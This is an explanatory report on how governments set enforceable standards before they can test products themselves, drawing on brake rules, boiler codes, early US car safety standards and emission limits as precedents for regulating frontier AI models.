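# How governments set enforceable standards for AI systems they cannot yet test themselves

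## What it takes to enforce a technical standard

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build a product, how well the product must perform, or how its maker must organise the work. Private committees of engineers write most standards, and companies mostly follow them by choice. A standard becomes enforceable when a government attaches a legal duty to it and can check whether a particular product complies. More than once, governments have wanted to bind an industry before they could check compliance, because they lacked the staff, could not get access to the product, or had no agreed way to test it. They now face this problem with the most capable AI models.

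Car brakes are a case where compliance can be checked. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a car braking from 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. Anyone with a test track and the right instruments can measure the stopping distance.

Governments now ask whether an AI model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, but nobody has a comparable test for that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the question. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and a set of tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half had the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025. Only nine people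 completed the core sequence, 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, their best estimate was that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval covers everything from a somewhat lower success rate to one more than doubled, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether the models helped.

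The result also applies less well to newer models, whereas a car design that stopped in 68 metres last year still stops in that distance. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that the models of 2026 no longer make.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined them more narrowly, as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a law. Legislators have since used criteria that are easier to establish: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or test results.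 An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, likens evaluations to laboratory experiments, which record behaviour in one set-up and often use it as a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly.

### The five parts of a requirement

An enforceable requirement needs a duty, a measurable criterion, a test procedure, someone who checks, and a sanction. The brake rule has all five. The duty covers passenger cars built since September 2000, and light trucks and buses built since September 2002. The criterion is stopping distance. For cars too slow to reach 100 km/h, the limit is S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in km/h and S the distance in metres. The formula gives 70 metres at 100 km/h and 46.4 metres at 80 km/h.

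The test procedure takes up most of the text. The air must be between 0 and 40 °C and the wind no stronger than 5 metres per second. The road must have a specified grip. The driver may press the pedal with no more than 500 newtons of force. The brakes go through 200 preparatory stops, and in the main test the car gets six attempts, at least one of which must come in within the distance. The fussiness is what makes the rule enforceable. Seventy metres on a grippy surface is a different demand from seventy metres on a slick one, and if the maker and the government could each pick their own conditions, every failed test would turn into an argument about the test. (US law obliges the regulator to state vehicle standards in objective terms.)

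The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does the checking. *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 135 Light Vehicle Brake Systems* (2005), from NHTSA's enforcement office, sets out the steps the agency's laboratories follow. Sanctions include recalls.

These parts can change separately. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade publication, describes a US proposal for automated cars without pedals. The proposal would keep every required stopping distance the same and change only how testers command the brakes and record the result.

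Suppose a legislature tried to write the pathogen rule in the same form, forbidding developers to release a model that gives a novice substantial help. It would have to define "substantial", which is currently left to the companies' judgement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its own thresholds for biological capability and decides which ones a model has crossed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, but below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one. The company holds the second judgement "with some uncertainty". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, notes that OpenAI calls some of its newest biology tests "exploratory". The companies' judgements may be sound, but a court could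 not fine a company for failing an exploratory test.

### Capacity, access and method

Regulators can be unable to test a product for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A capacity gap exists when the regulator lacks the staff, equipment or money to run a test. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives an example from government audits of American seafood inspection around 2001. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit each fish processor only once a year, usually to examine a single product line. On about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. A capacity gap leaves no one to check compliance, and it also weakens the sanction, since a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance that someone detects the offence. The duty, the criterion and the test procedure remain in place, so a bigger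 budget or borrowed inspectors can close the gap.

An access gap means that the regulator cannot reach the system or the information a test needs, even if it has a good test and people able to run it. Other regulators have legal powers to get such access. Drug companies must admit inspectors to their plants, and tax authorities can demand a firm's accounts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) traces such powers to an earlier policy decision about what firms must do, and therefore what the government may see; governments had yet to make most of that decision for AI.

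Outside evaluators of frontier models work largely on terms agreed with the developer. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using an API (an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs) and some information that Anthropic supplied. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For its broader view of AI research at the company, METR refers readers to a separate assessment based on much more internal information. These terms do not make the findings wrong, but they do mean that the evaluation's reach depended on Anthropic's consent. A regulator in that position could not carry out the test procedure if a developer refused, and would have to take the developer's word. The criterion would still be valid, and a statute granting access could solve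 the problem.

A method gap is worse, because nobody, inside or outside government, has a sound test for the hazard. Without a criterion or a test procedure, the checker has nothing to check and no violation can be established and sanctioned, so the duty is only an exhortation. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, distinguishes reliability (the same conditions give the same result) from validity (the result captures what it should). A written biology quiz can be perfectly reliable but may not be a valid measure of danger. Batalis points out that spotting errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence of being able to help a user rescue a failed experiment. Outside biology, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects similar complaints about the EU's AI Act from critics who see no agreed benchmarks for central concepts such as bias and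 interpretability.

Hong and colleagues' trial shows why staff and access do not make up for the lack of an adequate test method. They had an equipped laboratory, 153 participants and models without the usual safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate, but it would still take months, and someone would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

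### What a rule can fix

A design standard specifies how the maker must achieve a result. The brake rule includes some design standards, such as the requirements that the driver work the main brakes with a foot control and that the parking brake hold by friction and purely mechanical means. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as the brake rule's 70 metres, and leaves the design to the maker. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces the idea of performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi.

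Performance standards suit some AI well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes them for tasks such as reading medical scans, where people and machines can be scored on the same measure. The regulator could set the minimum at human performance at first and raise it as the systems improve. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, likewise see no reason to exempt an AI-assisted braking system from the ordinary brake test. They expect such standards to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have so many uses that the harmful outputs are too numerous, or too hard to define, for an outside regulator to monitor.

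A management-based rule requires a company to plan for, document and control its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer worked out when such a rule costs society less than the alternatives. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Management-based rules apply to the planning, design standards to the acting, and performance standards to the output. If the government can measure outputs at reasonable cost, a performance standard is usually enough. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can work out one good design and require every firm to use it. When outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, neither option works, and it makes sense to leave the planning to the firms, which know the most about the hazard.

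The main example is food. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped. Plants also differ from one another, so American regulators required each firm to list the hazards at every stage of its process, identify the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records.

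Frontier models meet both conditions, though the second less obviously. Their outputs are hard to measure. Only a handful of companies build them, using broadly similar methods, but Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable over time, and frontier AI technology is far from stable. The case for management-based rules here therefore rests more on the pace of change than on variety among firms.

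Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show a weakness in this approach. A company deciding whether to plan weighs the cost of planning against the payoff it expects from acting on the plan and any penalty for not planning. Suppose planning has a one-in-ten chance of turning up an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The expected payoff is then $100,000, and the company will plan unprompted if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that planning turns up a safety measure that the regulator will force on the company at a cost of $2 million, the expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning. In the same way, a rule that made developers act on alarming evaluation results without making them run good evaluations would give them a reason to run weak ones. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in most cases the government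 must enforce both the planning and the follow-through, and must be able to judge whether the planning was serious.

Regulators can find it hard to judge the plans that companies write. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, because they lacked the expertise in microbial contamination needed to judge the plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had non-compliant plans. The later record is better. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less foodborne illness after the food rules, and less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, though they add that good results are never guaranteed.

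In food, though, laboratory tests could eventually show whether the meat was clean. With a method gap, no such test exists. A management-based rule then leaves the company to find a measure, and the regulator has to judge that measure without having one of its own.

### Who checks, and when

Under self-certification, which the United States uses for car safety, the maker declares that its product complies and the regulator checks afterwards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) explains that this requires a technology mature enough, and performance consistent enough, for the maker and the regulator to follow the same procedure and measure the same thing. Reaching that point is slow. NHTSA first asked publicly what safety standards electric vehicles might need in 1991, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010. In the meantime, the agency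 could still order recalls for dangerous defects, because that power does not depend on a specific standard.

Requiring approval before sale lets the government decide before any harm occurs, but companies have to wait for the decision. Canada required fish processors to have their safety plans approved in advance, while the FDA, which had fewer resources per plant, reviewed plans only during inspections. Frontier AI has few developers, so the number of sites would be less of an obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues include licensing among their options for frontier models, along with a supervisory authority that can penalise violations.

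In a third-party assessment, a body other than the maker or the regulator checks compliance. Coglianese and Lazer see advantages in this because specialists can spread their expertise over many clients and the state needs fewer inspectors. But if the maker chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, and the government must watch the assessor as well as the maker.

Regulators can also take a test from a private standard, giving it legal force by citing it in a rule without reprinting it. This is called incorporation by reference. The brake rule, for example, requires testers to measure road grip with ASTM E1337-19, a method from the private standards body ASTM International. Incorporation gives regulators the benefit of years of engineering work, but it also keeps a particular edition in the law until someone amends it. In August 2026 the brake rule still relied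 on a 1976 document from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, for measuring the charge of an electric car's batteries. Governments also borrow from each other. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 135, Revision 4, Light Vehicle Brake Systems* (2025) takes its text from the American rule as it stood in July 2022.

Governments that could not yet test a product themselves have taken several routes, often more than one at a time. In an engineering exchange, company engineers supply the data, methods and comments that a regulator uses to write a requirement. When a government works through a standards body, it adopts a standard that a committee, usually a private one, has written or agrees to write. A phased mandate is binding from the start, but its scope, strictness or the share of products it covers increases on a timetable. Process certification covers how a company develops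 and verifies its product, and is used where no test of the finished product would be conclusive. In delegated checking, private bodies or the maker's own employees carry out inspections under the regulator's supervision.

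## 1905 to 1968: boilers and the first car safety standards

A government that cannot yet test a product can give legal force to rules that engineers have already written. American states did this with steam boilers in the 1910s, and the federal government did it with cars in 1967. Only boilers already had a corps of inspectors, which explains much of the difference in how the two sets of rules worked.

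### Boilers

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. After a second shoe-factory explosion, in Lynn, the state passed a law in 1907 creating a Board of Boiler Rules, with members drawn from boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. A manufacturer that sold across state lines might now have to build a different boiler for each state.

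In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a single set of rules that any state could adopt. The first edition of its boiler code carries the date 1914 and came out in 1915. At its centre is a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler shell may work:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

P is the pressure in pounds per square inch, TS the tensile strength of the steel plate, t its thickness in inches, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R the inside radius in inches. FS is the factor of safety, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. Take half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 85% as strong as the plate and a radius of 36 inches. The formula allows about 130 pounds per square inch, a fifth of the pressure at which the shell should burst. That margin covered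 what nobody could calculate, such as hidden flaws and later corrosion. The builder also had to fill the finished boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. (Water stores little energy under pressure, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks and does not explode.)

The code therefore gave states a criterion and a test procedure without requiring them to do any engineering. States still lacked the capacity to inspect thousands of boilers every year, but insurers were already doing so. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold policies that included regular inspections. Massachusetts accepted an inspection by an insurer's employee in place of its own if the employee had passed a state examination, and other states made similar arrangements as they adopted the code. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states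 and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. It commissioned inspectors who met a common standard, so that one state could accept a boiler inspected in another.

Insurers had a stronger reason to inspect well than an assessor whose only income is the owner's fees. Both want to keep the owner as a customer, but the insurer pays for the damage if it passes a bad boiler. It can also refuse cover until the owner makes repairs, and it sees enough boilers and accidents to learn which faults matter. The incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, and it depends on accidents being common enough for the insurer to price them. Boiler accidents were easily common enough at the turn of the century.

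### The government as a car buyer

Cars had engineering standards too, mostly from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), but no comparable inspectors. Congress began with the cars the government bought. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), part of an official history of highway safety policy, describes an August 1964 law that gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, a year to set safety requirements for government vehicles. In June 1965 GSA published 17 requirements for 1967 models, including padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, stronger door latches, dual brakes and impact-absorbing steering wheels.

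A buyer can enforce a standard without any power to punish, by refusing to buy. But manufacturers could still sell other customers cars without any of these features, and they strongly influenced what GSA required. One of GSA's two advisory committees consisted of industry representatives, who argued for limiting the requirements to optional equipment already on sale. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965, charged that GSA had let company engineers comment on the final draft right up to printing. He said the final version was weaker than the preliminary one from January 1965.

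Carmakers could meet the requirements with different steering column designs. In a frontal crash, a rigid column could drive the wheel into the driver's chest. According to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, General Motors announced in February 1966 that all its 1967 models would have a column that telescoped on impact. Ford planned to keep a rigid shaft for the time being, recessed below the rim of the wheel, which also met GSA's standard.

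### "Based upon existing safety standards"

In August 1966 the U.S. Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, which covered every new car sold in the country, including imports. It required the Secretary of Commerce to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by 31 January 1967, and new and revised ones a year later. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms.

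The Senate committee's report explained the clause about existing standards. The Act also paid for research, but the first standards were due before that research could produce anything useful, so the Secretary would have to start from public and private standards already in use. The committee named GSA's requirements, state rules and SAE's voluntary standards as possible sources. It wanted some protection in force quickly and better-founded rules later.

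William Haddon, the physician who headed the new safety agency, took office on 9 November 1966, less than three months before the final standards were due. The agency published 23 proposed standards on 3 December and announced the final set on 31 January, the last day allowed. Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament, confirms the January date.

Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, a study for the US transport department, traced where each of the original passenger-car standards came from. They listed 22, a figure that includes a few the agency issued separately from the January set. Fifteen came from GSA's requirements, and the lighting standard combined a GSA requirement with an SAE one. Two more came from SAE alone. The standard for window glass came from the American Standards Association, the one for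 seat belt assemblies from earlier federal regulations, and the one for installing seat belts from what manufacturers already did. Only the rule on wheel nuts and discs had no such ancestry. It was also the only one of the 22 that the industry later rejected as irrational. (The ratings come from a consultant who had spent the previous decade monitoring safety standards for the manufacturers' own association.)

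### What the manufacturers supplied, and what changed

In the original form of engineering exchange, the manufacturers' association gave the agency a list of 11 standards it thought practicable, and the companies assigned senior engineers to work out details with officials. The companies then commented on the proposals. Ford's general comments, which Bunch and Kubacki reprint, run to about twenty pages and combine legal argument with an explanation of how cars are made.

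Manufacturers nominally had seven months between the final standards and the proposed effective date of 1 September 1967, but Ford explained that it needed sample parts from its production tooling between 10 April and 8 May, which left three or four months at most. An official could hardly have worked out these dates from outside the company. Ford attached a detailed account of its development schedule, which it said it would have preferred to keep from competitors.

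Other comments were about measurement. Ford counted six assumptions it had to make before it could tell whether its cars met the proposed standard on interior padding and protection. It complained that some proposals relied on "test procedures not yet invented", a method gap in this report's terms. It also calculated that most of its cars would need mirrors sticking out about eight inches to give the proposed outside view, which would endanger cyclists and might breach state limits on vehicle width.

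Ford's brief used the clause about existing standards to argue that the initial standards were not meant to go significantly beyond current practice, and that the proposed rule on the strength of seat anchorages would be unlawful because it did. The statute requires only that the initial standards be "based upon" existing ones, which leaves room for a stricter number in a familiar test. Still, Congress had written the clause to save time, and it gave manufacturers a legal argument against any requirement their cars did not already meet.

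In public the companies were blunter. The Press' *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (1966) reported that the chairman of Chrysler had joined Henry Ford II in warning that the proposals could shut factories. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such industry predictions, quotes Henry Ford II calling many of the proposals "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible".

The final rules were milder in several respects. The agency moved the effective date from September 1967 to 1 January 1968. It dropped the proposal for head restraints, to which Ford had objected, but brought it back in the next round of standards. The agency had proposed that the steering wheel move back no more than three inches in a 30 mph barrier crash. Ford said five inches might be safer, and the final rule allowed five. After manufacturers sued over the interior protection standard, the agency withdrew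 it and wrote a new one with them. Ford had also objected to requiring that parking brakes work by friction and purely mechanical means, arguing that the Act left design to manufacturers, but the current brake rule still contains that requirement.

It is hard to say how many of these changes corrected mistakes and how many only made things easier for manufacturers. The mirror change looks like a correction. On the steering wheel, Ford cited promising experiments still under way, which the agency could not repeat because it had no test facility. This lack of capacity, usually a problem for enforcement, also weakened the agency's position when it was choosing the numbers.

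### One standard from document to rule

Standard 203, on protecting the driver from the steering column, shows the whole path from research to regulation. Crash research, mainly at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had identified energy-absorbing columns as one of the most promising ways to prevent deaths and injuries. Manufacturers, especially General Motors, then spent more than eight years developing them. In December 1965 SAE published J944, a laboratory procedure for measuring how hard a steering assembly strikes a driver. GSA also had a purchase requirement, 515/4a, on the same subject. Bunch and Kubacki describe Standard 203 as a rewrite of that requirement, forced by lack of time.

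The tester hits the steering wheel with a body block, a form shaped like a human torso, at 15 mph (24 km/h), following SAE's J944 or an approved equivalent. The force on the block's chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds (about 11,100 newtons). SAE's document supplied the test, and the federal rule added the limit and a legal duty to meet it. Another clause banned any steering assembly part that could catch the driver's clothing or jewellery in normal driving. Within a month the agency had to explain that "jewelry" meant watches, rings and bracelets without dangling parts.

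By the time of the rule, all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had steering columns that complied. For those cars, the standard did little more than prohibit a return to the older designs. It put more pressure on a manufacturer that had planned to keep a rigid shaft.

The agency tried twice to tighten the standard. In October 1967 it proposed limiting the pressure on the chest and how suddenly the force could build up. Volkswagen questioned whether anyone could measure that pressure accurately, Chrysler asked for firmer data on what the human body can tolerate, and the agency dropped the proposal. In 1970 it proposed raising the test speed to 20 mph and lowering the permitted force. The higher speed would have increased the energy of the impact by 78%, since energy rises with the square of speed. Every manufacturer objected, and the agency dropped that proposal too. By 1978 it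 had adopted only one amendment, which exempted cars with air bags at General Motors' request.

### Self-certification with very few tests

Under the Act's self-certification system, the manufacturer attached a permanent label to each car certifying that it met every applicable standard. It was an offence to sell a car that did not comply, or to issue a certificate when the manufacturer, using due care, had reason to know it was false. Congress dealt with the access gap from the start by letting officials enter factories and inspect records. The penalty was $1,000 per vehicle, up to $400,000 for a related series of violations. A manufacturer reached that ceiling at 400 cars, so the maximum fine for 100,000 defective cars was $4 per car.

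With fines that low, compliance depended a good deal on the chance of detection. Brenner (1969), the acting director of the National Highway Safety Bureau, as the agency was then called, told Congress how small that chance was and called the compliance programme "little more than a token effort". The standards in force in 1968 specified 131 tests for passenger cars, and about 500 car models came on to the American market each year, so running every test once on every model would have taken some 65,000 tests. By the end of 1968 the Bureau had completed 680 tests of all kinds.

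The Bureau had no test facility, so it hired eight independent laboratories, some of which had to improvise equipment. The laboratories also tested for industrial clients, and Brenner conceded that this created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Of the 680 tests, 79 indicated a failure, which was enough to show that a manufacturer's label could be wrong. The results don't give a failure rate for American cars, because the Bureau concentrated on products where it suspected trouble, and an indicated failure was not yet a proven violation.

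Tyres were the clearest success. The laboratories ran 414 complete tests against the tyre standard and found 72 failures on 38 tyres. The Bureau ordered tests on another 1,900, and two companies recalled about 83,000 tyres between them. A small programme could find violations when the test was cheap and already written down. The Bureau fell behind where there was no adequate existing standard to adopt. Congress had also ordered a system for grading tyre quality within two years, but the Bureau missed that deadline because it could find no suitable test for endurance, tread wear or grip. Standards for a car's stability and handling were also late, for lack of research.

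The duty to notify owners of defects reached much further than the tests did, and it applied whether or not any standard covered the defect. Between September 1966 and March 1969, manufacturers announced 369 safety campaigns covering 11.9 million vehicles. Brenner attributed the campaigns for about 2.5 million of those vehicles to action by the Bureau, mostly following up press articles and letters from owners.

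### Did the rules only describe existing cars?

Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that GSA's first requirements largely ratified what manufacturers already built. Since most of the first federal standards came from GSA, the criticism applies to them too. Every production car already had the windscreen wipers that Standard 104 required, and manufacturers had already put the required door latches on all their standard models. Brenner acknowledged that even the second year's standards mostly covered comparatively simple features, with little or no laboratory or field testing behind them. The threats of factory closures also look exaggerated in hindsight. NZPA-Reuter's *Bid By U.S. To Cut Road Toll* reported that by October 1967 manufacturers were incorporating most of the standards they had protested against.

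A defender of the Act can reply that even a rule copied from practice changes what a manufacturer may do. A feature that had been optional, or that only some companies fitted, became a condition of sale for everyone. Manufacturers also had to certify compliance, keep records and report defects, and Congress could build on those duties. Manufacturers at first promised to repair defects free of charge, but they broke that promise in 1971 and 1972, according to Olmstead's encyclopedia article on the law, *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. In 1974 Congress made free repair compulsory.

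The evidence is more mixed for the claim that the first standards were a base to tighten. The agency added new standards quickly, and in October 1967 it called for 47 more. But Standard 203 kept its original speed and force limit through its first decade. To go beyond an existing number, the agency needed its own evidence, and the clause that let it issue the first standards so quickly had only postponed the work of gathering it.

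It is hard to tell how many lives the standards saved. Brenner told Congress that road deaths had risen by 6.9% a year in the five years before the 1966 safety laws and by 2.3% a year in the two years after. But the first car standards took effect only in January 1968, so they applied to almost no cars on the road for half of the second period. Deaths kept rising until 1972, when they peaked at 54,589, according to the Federal Highway Administration, and fell sharply in 1974, after an oil embargo and a national speed limit. Olmstead reports that deaths fell by 17% between 1967 and 2001, and deaths per mile driven by 71%, but concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the standards from that of better roads, medicine and drink-driving laws.

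Studies of single features are easier to interpret. Charles Kahane, an analyst at the agency, estimated in 1981 that the new steering columns cut a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by about 12%, a large effect for one component. But General Motors had decided to fit the column before any rule for the general public required it, though regulation was plainly on the way. The standard can be credited only with the lives saved in cars whose makers would otherwise have left the column out.

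## 1970 to 2015: emission limits and air bags ahead of the technology

A technology-forcing rule sets a binding limit that manufacturers cannot yet meet and a deadline for meeting it. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare two American attempts, one on car exhaust and one on crash protection. They argue that how an agency carries out such a rule strongly affects whether the technology arrives and spreads. The first federal car standards, in 1967, mostly copied what manufacturers already did. From 1970, the government called for technology that hardly anyone was selling.

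A rule set ahead of the technology must specify the compliance test, even if it leaves the choice of technology open. The government had a usable exhaust test almost from the start. For air bags, it borrowed a test from the engineers' society, and a court rejected that test.

### Ninety per cent by 1975

Before 1970, federal emission limits had to stay within what existing technology could achieve, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975-model cars emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, an ingredient of smog) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, measured against 1971 cars, was due a year later.

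In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then a few months old, set the limits for the first two cuts at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. It prescribed the test procedure at the same time. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

Congress knew the limits might prove unachievable, so it let EPA's administrator suspend them for one year. The administrator first had to find that the suspension was essential to the public interest, that the company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, and that the company had shown effective technology would not be available in time. The results of a continuing National Academy of Sciences study also could not contradict the company on the technology. The administrator had 60 days to decide.

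Volvo applied in March 1972, followed by International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors. William Ruckelshaus, the administrator, refused them all in May because they had not persuaded him that the technology was unavailable. The four American companies went to court.

### How an agency may predict

Ruckelshaus had results from 500 test cars. Car manufacturers had run 384 of them and makers of emission controls the other 116, and EPA had subpoenaed many of these companies to get the data. Only one car had met both limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The records were poor as well. Companies did not always name the fuel, seldom fully explained the adjustments they had made to an engine, and mostly did not repeat a test even when the result looked odd. EPA therefore had to predict how the cars would perform, and it used a simple formula:

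emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor measures how emissions change as a car ages, and in particular as its catalytic converter ages. The converter is a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into harmless gases. EPA's average hydrocarbon factor for Ford was 0.80, which implies that the cars would get cleaner with use. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would end up at 0.24 grams with EPA's factor, well within the limit, and at 0.75 grams with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit. General Motors had not tested the type of converter EPA preferred, so EPA started with the emissions of GM cars without a converter and calculated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would have removed.

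In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal accepted that EPA could rely on prediction. The court rejected the companies' argument that "available" technology had to exist when they applied, because engineers could keep improving a system during the two years it takes to prepare a factory for a new model. But EPA was using its prediction to override the only test results anyone had, so it had to show that its method was reliable. It had not explained several of its assumptions or its departures from the Academy's method, and it gave no estimate of its own error, although the Academy put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20 to 30%. The forecast for the three big companies relied on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

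The court also concluded that wrongly refusing a one-year delay would do more harm than granting one needlessly. A needless delay would do little harm because the 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled cars. If EPA refused the delay and one of the big three could not comply, EPA could in theory stop that company from selling cars, but nobody believed it would do so rather than relax the limit at the last moment. The company that had invested most in clean cars would then be selling models that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. Ford was ahead of General Motors at the time and stood to lose the most.

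Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think judges were competent to assess deterioration factors. He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its method before it decided, even if that took another month. The two opinions differ over what courts should do, but they place much the same duty on an agency with little data, which is to set out its method where people with better data can challenge it. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats the suspension hearings of 1972 to 1975 as part of how EPA built its own knowledge of the technology.

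The court sent the case back. In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), dated 11 April, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, with stricter ones for California. These were tighter than the 1.6 and 19 that Ford, the leading company, had said it could manage, which were about half of what 1974 cars were allowed to emit. Most manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to meet the interim limits.

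### When the limits took effect

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Model year due | Model year in force | Limits in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 1.5 from 1975 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some engines until 1983 | 15 from 1975, 7.0 in 1980 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages | 3.1 in 1975, 2.0 from 1977, 1.0 from 1981 |

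After the first suspension, Congress postponed the limits in 1974, during the energy crisis, and EPA postponed them again in 1975. The White House (1975) asked for looser limits partly because officials had recently recognised health risks from the catalytic converter, which could produce a mist of sulphuric acid. Manufacturers also argued that stricter limits would force them to drop models and lay off workers. In 1977 Congress set the deadlines that finally held for the first two pollutants. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from the trade association of emission-control suppliers, blames both Congress and the agencies for the delays but says the period brought substantial progress. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record put the interim limits at 83% of the way to the final goal.

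The nitrogen oxide limit slipped furthest, partly because it was the hardest to meet and partly because EPA concluded in 1973 that its method for measuring nitrogen dioxide in city air was unreliable and had overstated the problem. This undermined some of the evidence for needing a 90% cut, though the exhaust test was sound.

### A common driving cycle and a government laboratory

A limit in grams per mile means little without a standard way to drive the car during the test, because a cold engine pollutes more than a warm one and hard acceleration pollutes more than cruising. Federal officials first used a test from California, which had regulated exhaust before the federal government did. The test repeated a sequence of seven driving modes, such as idling and cruising. For 1972 models, officials replaced it with a more realistic cycle based on a recording of a car driven along a commuting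 route in Los Angeles.

The test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. After the car has sat at room temperature for at least 12 hours, a driver starts it and follows a prescribed speed trace for 1,372 seconds, covering about 7.5 miles at an average of just under 20 mph. Instruments dilute the exhaust with air and collect samples in bags for analysis. The 1975 version added a ten-minute stop and a repeat of the first 505 seconds with the engine warm. Dynamometers at the time could not handle hard acceleration, so the engineers cut it from the trace, and EPA did not add a separate test for aggressive driving until the 1990s.

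EPA opened a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, near Detroit, in 1971, but it was never large enough to test every model. Manufacturers ran most of the tests on prototypes and applied for a certificate, without which they could not sell the model. They drove some cars for 50,000 miles to calculate a deterioration factor, which measured how much emissions rose with mileage, and others for 4,000 miles to measure the emissions that the factor would multiply. EPA reviewed the results and called in some of the cars to repeat the test. By the 2010s it was retesting about 15% of models. Later in the 1970s it also began ordering tests of cars straight from the assembly line, and it could recall cars already on the road if they failed in use.

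EPA's laboratory gave it results that did not depend on the American carmakers. In late 1972, while the big three were arguing in court that the 1975 limits could not be met, EPA tests showed a small Honda meeting both limits with a new engine and no catalyst. This made it hard to claim flatly that the limits were impossible to meet, though it did not prove that a heavy American saloon could meet them.

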